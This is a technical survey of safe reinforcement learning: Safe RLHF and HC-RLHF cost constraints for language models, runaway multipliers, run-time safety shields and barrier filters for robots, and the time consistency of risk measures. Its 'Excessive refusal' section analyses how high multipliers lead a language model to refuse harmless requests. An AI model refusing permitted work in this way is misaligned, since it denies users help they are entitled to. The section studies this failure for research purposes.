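Language models are now a major application of primal-dual training with learned costs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second network learns to score responses by predicted preference, and the language model is trained to maximize that score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits the score in two, using a reward model to predict how helpful a response is and a cost model to predict how harmful it is.

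For the cost model, crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. The probability that response y₁ is judged more harmful than y₂ is modelled as

P(y₁ more harmful) = 1/(1 + exp(C(y₂) − C(y₁)))

where C is the cost. Comparisons alone cannot say which responses are acceptable, because adding 5 to both costs changes nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore used the labels to set the zero point, training the model to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

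The constraint is first stated as a cost C ≤ 0 for every response, then replaced with a limit on the average cost because the strict version is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. The average limit allows some harmful responses. For example, if nine responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, which still meets the limit.

After three rounds of data collection and training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness improved. People judged the harmfulness of the responses, so the drop does not depend on the cost model's own scores. In each round, the cost model ranked about a quarter of the test pairs incorrectly, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time. Training still treated the model's output as the true cost and did not allow for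 uncertainty in the human judgements or the model's predictions.

### High-confidence constraints

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test. During training, it requires

average cost + K × SD of the cost across responses ≤ τ

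where τ is the limit and K grows with the required confidence and shrinks with the number of samples. After training, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the reserved prompts. It returns the trained model only if this bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". The separate test matters because training has already searched for a model that looks safe on the training prompts.

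Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The sample average must be close to normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and users must send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. People who deliberately rephrase harmful requests would break the second assumption.

The formula resembles CAL's, but the margin covers a different uncertainty, the error from testing a limited number of prompts. If the cost varies between responses with a standard deviation of 5, the final margin with 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1 is only about 0.1. If the cost model scores a certain kind of harmful answer too low, more prompts will shrink the margin without revealing the mistake. A margin for errors in the cost model could be calculated from several cost models trained on the human judgements, just as one can be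 calculated from several constraint hypotheses.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate safe from unsafe responses. This training does not tie a cost of zero to what people consider safe, so the guarantee covers only whether the score stays below a chosen limit.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. Every model passed the final test, so the trials did not show how often the method would return no solution in harder cases. Another experiment tested five limits, from 0 down to −12, with only one run per setting. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

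GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF in 29%. For helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 30%. In this test, the more cautious training did not make the model less helpful.

### Constraining the whole distribution

Even when a model's average cost is confidently below a limit, the model can still produce rare, very harmful responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of each model's responses from lowest to highest and compares them at each percentile. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher than the reference model's at any percentile. Developers can give more weight to the highest percentiles, and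 CVaR is a special case of this weighting.

RAD trains with a weaker condition than the ideal. It adds up the cost reductions relative to the reference model and requires the total to reach a minimum, but does not subtract cost increases at other percentiles. If the new model's cost is 1 lower over 90% of the distribution and 100 higher over the rest, the total is still 0.9. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% would reduce it to zero, so the total depends heavily on the choice of weights. In the paper's experiments, RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful prompts, and was about as helpful. RAD also relies on a single learned cost model.

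### Runaway multipliers

A margin can leave no policy within the budget, even when the original problem has a solution. The multiplier then rises forever. In the delivery example without an escort, B meets the budget at k = 1, but at k = 2 all three remaining routes exceed it.

The update rule can make the increase very fast. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to images, changes the logarithm of the multiplier:

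ln λ(new) = ln λ + α λ × (excess cost)

This keeps λ positive, but its updates grow with λ. With α = 0.1 and a constant excess of 2, λ rises from 1 to 6.3 in five updates and to about 1,750 in seven. The method also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the training steps from growing with λ. But this does not restore the balance between the goals, since at λ = 99 the cost receives 99% of the weight.

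OptPess-LP and DOPE avoid the problem by using their known safe policy until the pessimistic constraint has a solution. For OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the multiplier, and this limit rises as the safest known cost approaches the budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) borrowed PID control, an engineering method that responds to the current violation, its accumulated total and its rate of change. This can damp the swings but cannot make an impossible constraint satisfiable.

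HC-RLHF may return no solution, which Chittepu and colleagues count as safe. That is reasonable if the developer then releases nothing. But Chittepu and colleagues also mention going back to the base model, which may be worse than the rejected one. In the Safe RLHF experiment, the original model gave harmful responses to more than half of the test prompts.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. This penalty cannot grow without limit, but someone has to choose its size. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

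### Excessive refusal

Training with a high multiplier can also make a language model refuse harmless requests. Suppose a harmless answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −0.5, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. The answer scores 3 + 0.5λ and the refusal 2λ, so the model will refuse if λ is above 2. Both responses are safe, but because the constraint is on average cost, the refusal's extra margin of safety can offset harmful answers elsewhere.

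Safe RLHF limits this by lowering the multiplier once the average cost is within the budget. Dai and colleagues report that in the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of increasing it. This adjustment works only if the cost estimate is reasonably accurate. A large margin keeps the estimate above the budget for longer, so the multiplier stays high and training continues to favor refusals.

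RAD lets developers choose a stricter weighting for a medical assistant than for a general one, but they have to train a separate model for each. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response. This trade-off still depends on how well the learned cost separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

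## Checking actions at run time against a learned constraint

A trained policy can meet its constraint on average and still occasionally propose a forbidden action. A safety filter, or shield, checks each action just before the robot carries it out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), building them from rules in temporal logic. A filter does not depend on how the policy works (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026), so the same filter can check actions from a neural network or a person with a joystick.

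At every time step, the loop runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the result and estimates the probability that the action breaks the constraint or leads to a state from which a violation is unavoidable.
3. If this probability is low enough, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it edits the action slightly or replaces it with a backup.

When the constraint is known, engineers often look for an invariant set, a set of permitted states that the robot never has to leave. The filter then only has to keep the robot inside it. When the constraint is uncertain, a set that is safe under one hypothesis may be unsafe under another, so the filter has to work with probabilities or margins.

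### A probabilistic shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define a shield for problems with a finite list of states. Let val(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the robot takes action a in state s and then makes the safest possible choices. The shield allows the action if

δ · val(s, a) ≤ min over a′ of val(s, a′)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. The designer computes the values in advance and stores them in a table, so the check at run time is quick. At least one action always passes.

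In their work, the constraint is known and the risk comes from other moving agents. For an inferred constraint, the value can include the posterior probability of the hypotheses that the robot would violate. In the delivery example, the values are 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.02 for C and zero for the escort. Because the lowest value is zero, the shield allows only the escort whenever δ is above zero. Without an escort, C is the safest route, and the shield allows only C at δ = 0.5, B and C at δ = 0.2, and all three routes at δ = 0.05.

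The rule compares actions with one another rather than with a fixed limit. This keeps the robot moving when every action is risky, but makes the rule very strict when one action is perfectly safe.

### Small risks at every step

Passing this check at every step does not keep the total risk low, because the values assume safe choices later and the policy may not make them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that adds a 10% risk.

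At δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action both times, since each one raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. An agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 27.1%. With ten such choices, the total would be about 69%.

If the limit is 20%, the agent may take either risky action but not both, so the shield has to record what the agent has already done. For inferred constraints, it also has to record which hypothesized constraints the path has already violated, since each counts toward the limit only once.

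Memory does not solve the problem completely. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a safe action and a forbidden one. If the total probability of taking a forbidden action is limited to 50%, a policy may choose the forbidden action in one room but not in both. When the robot is in the left room, the shield cannot tell what the policy would have done in the right one. If it blocks the forbidden action, it may interfere with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the action, it must block the forbidden action in the right room, which interferes with a different policy that also meets the limit.

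Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both.

They tested several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the situations that did not occur. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those situations. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it does not guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit.

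A better shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds others from a log of the policy's past proposals, recalculating the worst-case total risk after each addition. It stayed within the limit and was much less restrictive than the pessimistic shield, but it can need a very large log.

### Control barrier functions with an uncertainty margin

For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, use a filter that solves

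minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − φ) h(sₜ)

Here u_policy is the proposed action, u is the action the robot will carry out, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that u leads to. The robot may use up at most a fraction φ of its remaining margin in one step, where φ is between 0 and 1. The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise makes the smallest change needed to meet it.

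If h is uncertain, so is the difference h(sₜ₊₁) − (1 − φ) h(sₜ). Let m(u) be the mean of this difference and SD(u) its standard deviation. The filter then requires

m(u) − k · SD(u) ≥ 0

If the difference has a normal distribution, k = 1.645 makes the condition hold with a probability of at least 95% at that step.

Suppose a robot is 8 metres along a hallway and estimates that a forbidden area begins at 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. With φ = 0.2 and no margin, the robot may advance by 20% of the remaining 2 metres, or 40 centimetres. With a margin of k = 2 standard deviations, the filter treats the edge as being at 9 metres and allows 20 centimetres. If the policy then proposes a 30-centimetre step, the filter shortens it to 20.

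The robot never passes the 9-metre mark, so the whole trip is safe unless the true edge is closer than that, which has a probability of about 2.3%. The risk does not grow with the number of steps because every step depends on the same uncertain edge.

A filter has to solve this problem many times per second. In continuous time, with known dynamics, m(u) is linear in the action and SD(u) is the length of a vector that is also linear in it. The condition then has the form

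k‖Lu + l‖ ≤ c · u + b

where the matrix L, the vectors l and c and the number b depend on the current state. This is a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Aali and Liu (2024), in *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes*, obtain such a constraint when the robot's dynamics are uncertain, and derive the exact conditions under which some action satisfies it.

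Two other papers treat the constraint itself as uncertain. *Gaussian Control Barrier Functions* (2022) represents h with a Gaussian process, using the mean as the belief about safety and the variance as the uncertainty. *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (2022) allows both the constraint and the dynamics to be uncertain, and includes a version that uses worst-case error bounds instead of probabilities.

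### When the filter blocks everything

A large margin can rule out every useful action. If the standard deviation in the hallway example were 1.2 metres, the filter would treat the edge as being at 7.6 metres, behind the robot. The robot would have to move back at least 8 centimetres, and if it could not, no action would meet the condition.

The car study by Chou and colleagues suggests that, with a Gaussian process, this can happen in most places far from the demonstrations. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) reports a case in which the filter stayed active throughout. The robot satisfied every constraint but did not reach its targets.

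### Dead ends and safe backups

A predictive safety filter checks more than one step ahead. It searches for a short plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a state where the robot can remain safe. It stores this plan, and if it cannot find a new one at the next step, the robot carries out the rest of the stored plan.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses braking as the backup, so its look-ahead must exceed the time the vehicle needs to stop. The car in the earlier braking example travels at 10 metres per second and needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. It covers only 7.5 metres in the first second of braking, so a filter that looked one second ahead would find no collision with a wall 8 metres away, even though the car could no longer stop in time.

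Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. A longer horizon would have taken more computation and allowed errors in the learned model of the ghosts to accumulate. The table gives results from 300 training games per setting.

| Board | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
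|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score on every board. But with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded, and once that happened, even the safest move could be bad.

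This shield needs no separate backup because it always allows the safest action, however dangerous that is. A filter that enforces a fixed level of safety needs a backup so that it has an acceptable action available whenever it rejects a proposed one. The robot must also start in a state from which the backup works under every hypothesis the filter guards against, as with the backup policies discussed earlier.

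### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter for robots that work from camera images. It uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a short list of numbers z, called a latent state, and predicts how z changes after each action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The filter computes a safety value

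V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state and γ is a discount factor. Apart from discounting, V is the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it does its best from now on, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The filter passes a proposed action if the value of the next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest value.

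The world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, the data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden region, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place. The new method, UNISafe, therefore trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. If u is this disagreement and u_max the most allowed, it replaces ℓ(z) with

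min{ ℓ(z), k(u_max − u) }

for some positive constant k. Too much disagreement now counts as a failure, and because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states that lead to unfamiliar ones.

Seo and colleagues set u_max using conformal prediction. They record a high percentile of the disagreement on each held-out run, then choose a limit above most of these values. With 99 runs and a 5% error rate, the limit is the 95th smallest value. This limits false alarms on familiar runs, but it does not guarantee that every unfamiliar danger will exceed the limit.

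In a test with a simulated car and no failures in the training data, the resulting filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the limit by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

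| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| COMBO, adapted as a filter | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, though one run in five still failed. The version in the fourth row, which does not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. COMBO, a method that uses cautious value estimates without measuring uncertainty, filtered over half of the actions but did not reduce the failure rate, so frequent intervention does not show that a filter works.

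Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter that considered only known failures.

The uncertainty in these tests is about what will happen, not what is forbidden. If the training data contain many trips through a hospital ward and nobody labelled them as violations, the networks' predictions about the ward will agree and the filter will let the robot in. A filter for inferred constraints would also need to measure disagreement between constraint hypotheses.

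### Inferring a constraint from a filter's edits

A filter's edits can reveal a constraint. Nguyen and colleagues consider robots that carry furniture together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. The other robot compares the action its partner had planned with the edited action. The filter makes the smallest change that meets the barrier condition, so the robot can infer the obstacle's direction from the direction of the edit. The edited action meets the condition with equality, so the robot can also work out the distance.

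For example, suppose φ = 0.2, the obstacle is a circle with a radius of 1 metre, and the partner has moved half a metre straight towards it. If t is the remaining distance to the centre, then

t² − 1 = 0.8 [ (t + 0.5)² − 1 ]

The only positive solution is about 4.45 metres. One edit is enough here because the second robot already knows the form of the filter and the size of the obstacle.

In 100 simulated trials, the method found 90% of the obstacles, and the robots averaged 0.1 collisions per trial. When the partner's filter enforced only the distance to the obstacle, without the barrier condition, it reacted so late that the method found 19% of the obstacles and the robots averaged 5.6 collisions. Another approach, which searched for obstacles that would reproduce the edited action, found 80% but also inferred 7.4 nonexistent obstacles per trial. Two real four-legged robots joined by a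 rope used the method to get around an object and through a gap between walls.

If the partner is also keeping a set distance from its teammate, the edit may reflect both constraints. The method then has one more unknown than equations and returns a solution close to its initial guess. Several obstacle positions can explain the same edit, so a cautious planner would keep a probability distribution over them.

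### Training with the filter on

The Pac-Man scores come from training with the shield on. The agent lost fewer games early, so it had more chances to learn how to win. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

A policy trained with a filter may depend on it. If the filter replaces every dangerous action, the policy is never exposed to the consequences, so training does little to discourage it from proposing such actions. The problem is worse if the learning algorithm assigns the replacement action's reward to the proposed one. Removing the filter after training could then be unsafe. If a filter is added only after training, the policy has not learned what to do when the filter overrides it. This may be one reason UNISafe left more block-pulling runs unfinished.

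*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) changes the policy's probabilities instead of rejecting actions. It multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a policy is equally likely to choose an action that is 90% safe and one that is 30% safe, the new probabilities are 75% and 25%. The learning algorithm can take this adjustment into account, and the paper proves that training converges, which rejection-based shields do not guarantee. But the adjusted policy in this example still has a 25% risk of a violation, so the method does not enforce a limit on risk.

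A filter that keeps the robot out of every uncertain place also stops it from collecting the data that could reduce the uncertainty. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the robot stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. This can free a stuck robot, but it allows more risk when the filter rates every useful action as dangerous.

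## When the belief changes during execution

A robot's belief about a constraint can change during a trip, for example when it sees a warning sign or someone corrects it. A plan that met the risk limit at the start may then exceed it, even if the robot knew it might receive new information. Planners deal with this in several ways, each with its own drawbacks.

### The warning sign

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut and finish its trip in 10 minutes. It will find a warning sign at the shortcut's entrance with probability 0.2. The probability that the shortcut is forbidden is 0.4 if the sign is there and 0.025 if it isn't. At the entrance, the robot can still choose a permitted detour, which makes the whole trip take 20 minutes.

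The fastest plan is always to take the shortcut. Its total probability of a violation is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10

so it passes a 10% limit at the start. But once the sign appears, the probability is 40%, and the plan fails the same limit. Planning with this limit therefore lacks time consistency, which would require the plan judged best at the start to remain best, by the same criterion, after new information. At the start, the low risk without a sign offsets the high risk with one. After the robot has seen the sign, only the high risk is left.

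A limit on CVaR has the same problem. Suppose a violation counts as a loss of 1, the tail is the worst 20% of cases (q = 0.2), and the CVaR limit is 0.5. At the start, violations make up half of the tail, so the CVaR is 0.5 and the plan meets the limit. After the sign, violations fill the tail and the CVaR rises to 1.0, above the limit. Without the sign, the CVaR is 0.025/0.2, or 0.125.

A CVaR limit can also rule out a plan at the start that it would allow no matter what the agent learns later. Suppose a plan has an equal chance of leading to one of two situations. In the first, it always costs 0.5. In the second, it costs 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The CVaR over the worst 20% of cases is 0.5 in each situation but 0.625 at the start, because the worst 20% at the start combines the costs of 1 with some of the costs of 0.5. A chance constraint cannot do this, since the probability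 of a violation at the start is an average of the later probabilities.

### Committing to the plan or solving again

The robot can commit to its first plan and take the shortcut despite the sign. This keeps the total risk at 10% and the trip at 10 minutes. However, the robot sometimes proceeds even when its updated estimate of the risk is 40%, and it ignores any new information that the plan did not account for.

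It can instead solve the problem again after each observation, as the 2020 planner by Chou and colleagues does. The robot then takes the detour when it sees the sign. Its total risk falls to 2%, and its average time rises to 12 minutes.

Solving again does not always reduce the risk. If the robot applies a new 10% limit to the rest of the trip each time it solves, small risks can add up, as they can with a shield that checks each step separately.

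A robot that replans may also base its first move on a plan it will later abandon. Suppose a safe main road takes 15 minutes from the start, while turning back at the sign makes the whole trip 45 minutes. The robot heads for the shortcut because it plans to take it in either case. It then turns back on 20% of trips, for an average of 17 minutes and a 2% risk, so the main road would have been faster and safer. A planner can avoid this mistake by predicting at the start what the robot will do at the sign.

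### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure builds this foresight into the criterion. The planner works backwards from the end of the trip, replacing each possible future with its risk value and then measuring the risk of those values:

nested value = CVaR_q[ CVaR_q(C | observation) ]

For the plan that always takes the shortcut, the inner values are 1.0 with probability 0.2 and 0.125 with probability 0.8. The worst 20% of cases are those where there is a sign, so the nested value is 1.0 and the planner rejects the plan from the start. The plan that takes the shortcut only if there is no sign has a nested value of 0.125, which is within the limit.

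Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009; journal version 2010). *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the condition behind it. If two plans have the same immediate cost, and the first is at least as good as the second after every possible observation, the first must also be at least as good now. Under a few basic assumptions, only recursive risk measures of this kind satisfy this condition.

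However, nested values are hard to interpret, a drawback that *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also notes. Without a sign, the shortcut has a 10% probability of a violation and a CVaR of 0.5. Adding a sign that the robot ignores raises the nested value to 1.0, although the probability of every cost stays the same. The nested value can also be too low. In the example with two equally likely situations, it is 0.5, while the CVaR of the whole plan is 0.625.

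A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the cost. According to *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026), the average and the worst case are the only law-invariant coherent measures that give the same value whether a planner applies them once or in stages. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, if coherence is not required, the entropic risk measure also has this property. It averages an exponential of the cost and then takes a logarithm.

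Nesting makes the ranking of plans consistent, but a plan that meets a fixed limit at the start may still exceed it later. Suppose the sign appears with probability 0.1 and the shortcut is certain to be permitted if it doesn't appear. The nested value of always taking the shortcut is then 0.5, which meets the limit, but the value after the sign appears is still 1.0. Expected cost has the same problem, even though it is time consistent as an objective. With a violation cost of 1, expected cost equals the violation probability, so it rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when the sign appears.

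Each further observation adds a layer, so with five layers at q = 0.2, the value can depend on as little as 0.03% of all cases. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR over the posterior at every step of the recursion, which can count doubt about one fixed fact many times, much as the stepwise planner in Inverse Reward Design did. Such values are also hard to compute, as *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) notes for planning with a Bayesian posterior.

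### Carrying the remaining risk

The robot can also include its remaining permitted risk in its state. It starts with a limit of 0.10 and assigns a new limit to each possible observation, so that the average of the new limits, weighted by the probability of each observation, is at most 0.10. Limits of 0.4 with the sign and 0.025 without it satisfy this condition and make the shortcut acceptable in both cases, while the total risk stays at 0.10. Only one of the observations will occur, so this calculation does not need the union bound used to divide risk among time steps.

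In the example, the robot acts as if it had committed to its first plan, but it can still replan within its current limit, for instance if someone opens a safer path. The drawbacks are the same 40% risk after the sign and a larger planning problem.

*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar idea for expected cost. Its policy chooses a cost budget along with each action, and the method divides that budget among the possible next states. Other methods subtract the cost so far from a fixed budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) traces this kind of tracking to Xu and Mannor (2011), who kept a running total of reward to plan with chance constraints.

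Adding the remaining budget to the state can make the problem much larger. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) rounds the budget to one of 2H/ε values, where H is the number of steps and ε here is the permitted error. With 20 steps and an error of 0.1, there are 400 values, so a grid of 25 cells becomes a problem with 10,000 states.

The planner can minimize CVaR exactly if its state includes the cost so far. For a fixed threshold σ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, it works backwards from the end to minimize the average amount by which the total cost exceeds σ. It then repeats the calculation for other values of σ. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses this kind of expanded state for a range of risk measures.

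A robot that never observes its true cost would have to keep a separate total for each hypothesis, so four hypotheses with 400 possible totals each allow up to 25.6 billion combinations.

### The dispute over CVaR decompositions

Many researchers tracked the tail share, which always lies between 0 and 1, instead of the cost. In the warning-sign example, a tail share of 0.2 can become 0.8 after the sign and 0.05 without it, which again averages 0.2. The CVaR is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after the sign and 0.025/0.05 = 0.5 without it, the same as at the start.

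The general formula for costs is

CVaR_q(C) = max over ζ of Σₛ ζₛ · CVaR at tail share qζₛ/pₛ of (C | s)

Here pₛ is the probability of observation s. An imaginary opponent chooses new probabilities ζₛ that must add up to 1 and keep every tail share at or below 1. In the example, the opponent raises the probability of the sign from 0.2 to 0.8.

The formula is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015, Chow and colleagues used it to choose a policy, and many later papers adopted their method. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the method can give the wrong answer, however finely the planner divides the range of tail shares.

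Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and a tail share of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can accept a return of 0 or take a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. In the second, it always gets 10. If it refuses the gamble, the worst half of cases return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, for an average of −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

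The error arises because the agent must choose its policy before the opponent chooses the new probabilities, but the decomposition lets the agent pick the best action for each choice the opponent could make. The numbers here are returns, so the opponent tries to minimise the result. It does this by giving the first state a probability of 0.6, which makes the two actions look equally good and produces the value of 4. No policy achieves this value, and an agent that broke the tie in favour of the gamble would get −14.

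Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition does work for value-at-risk, because the policy and the division of the tail share both maximize the same quantity, so their order does not matter. The problem does not affect methods that track the accumulated reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines the problem further, and *Risk-Aware Robotics* describes nested measures as a partial remedy.

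### Planning with the belief as part of the state

A robot that expects to learn on the way also needs to include its current belief in the state it plans with. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues show why with a small example in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026). A process earns 1 at each step and then continues with a fixed but unknown probability, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, the expected total is about 1.386. The usual backward calculation gives about 1.347. A process that is still running is more likely to have a high probability of continuing, but the calculation discards this evidence after each step.

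They prove that, among monotone law-invariant measures, only the best case and the worst case allow such a calculation over ordinary states when the dynamics are fixed but unknown. The average would also work if the dynamics were drawn afresh at every step. The theorem covers unknown dynamics; if only the costs are unknown and no new evidence arrives during execution, a planner can still average them.

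*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) combines beliefs with CVaR. Its planner tracks the agent's position, the remaining tail share and the history, which determines the belief. The imaginary opponent can make both bad models and bad luck more likely, but it can't multiply the probability of any complete history by more than 1/q. At q = 0.2 the limit is 5, so it could, for example, make an unfavourable model 2.5 times as likely and an unlucky outcome under that model twice as likely.

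The planner explores possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. Rigter and colleagues tested it in a betting game with unknown odds and on a simulated car crossing a city with unknown traffic. The table gives results from 2,000 runs, and higher numbers are better. The first three methods aimed to maximize CVaR at q = 0.2.

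| Method | Betting: average | Betting: worst 20% | Driving: average | Driving: worst 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief and CVaR, tree search | 46.84 | 20.09 | 38.33 | 27.76 |
| Belief and CVaR, policy gradient | 46.65 | 19.85 | 49.67 | 24.70 |
| Average model and CVaR | 39.86 | 19.33 | 36.64 | 20.42 |
| Belief, average return only | 59.36 | 17.07 | 50.16 | 21.46 |

In the driving task, tree search clearly improved the worst fifth of trips but made the average much worse. In the betting game, the three CVaR methods' results were too close to tell apart, given standard errors of about 1.

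The benefit of keeping a belief was clearer at q = 0.03. In the worst 3% of games, the planner that used the average model lost all 10 units of its starting money, while tree search kept almost all of them. The average model gives a 1 in 11 chance of losing each bet, so a 0.8% chance of losing the first two. Under the actual belief, losing the first bet suggests that the odds are bad, which raises the chance of losing both to about 5%.

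Hau and colleagues say their counterexample refutes the claimed optimality of this planner and others. The results in the table are still valid measurements, because they come from simulated runs rather than the planner's estimates. But as in the payload test by Chou and colleagues, each run drew its true model from the planner's prior, so the runs do not test whether that prior is accurate. The method also needs much more computation on longer tasks, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

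Rigter and colleagues studied a problem without constraints. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) plans with beliefs under a limit on the probability of failure, but it assumes that the agent knows what counts as a failure and is uncertain about its own state.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, argues that the best decision in a given state should not depend on states that can no longer occur. A robot that enters the shortcut despite the sign violates this principle, since it accepts a 40% risk because the risk would have been low without a sign. Consistency also has a practical benefit, as the robot in the main-road example changed its plan and was both slower and less safe than it could have been.

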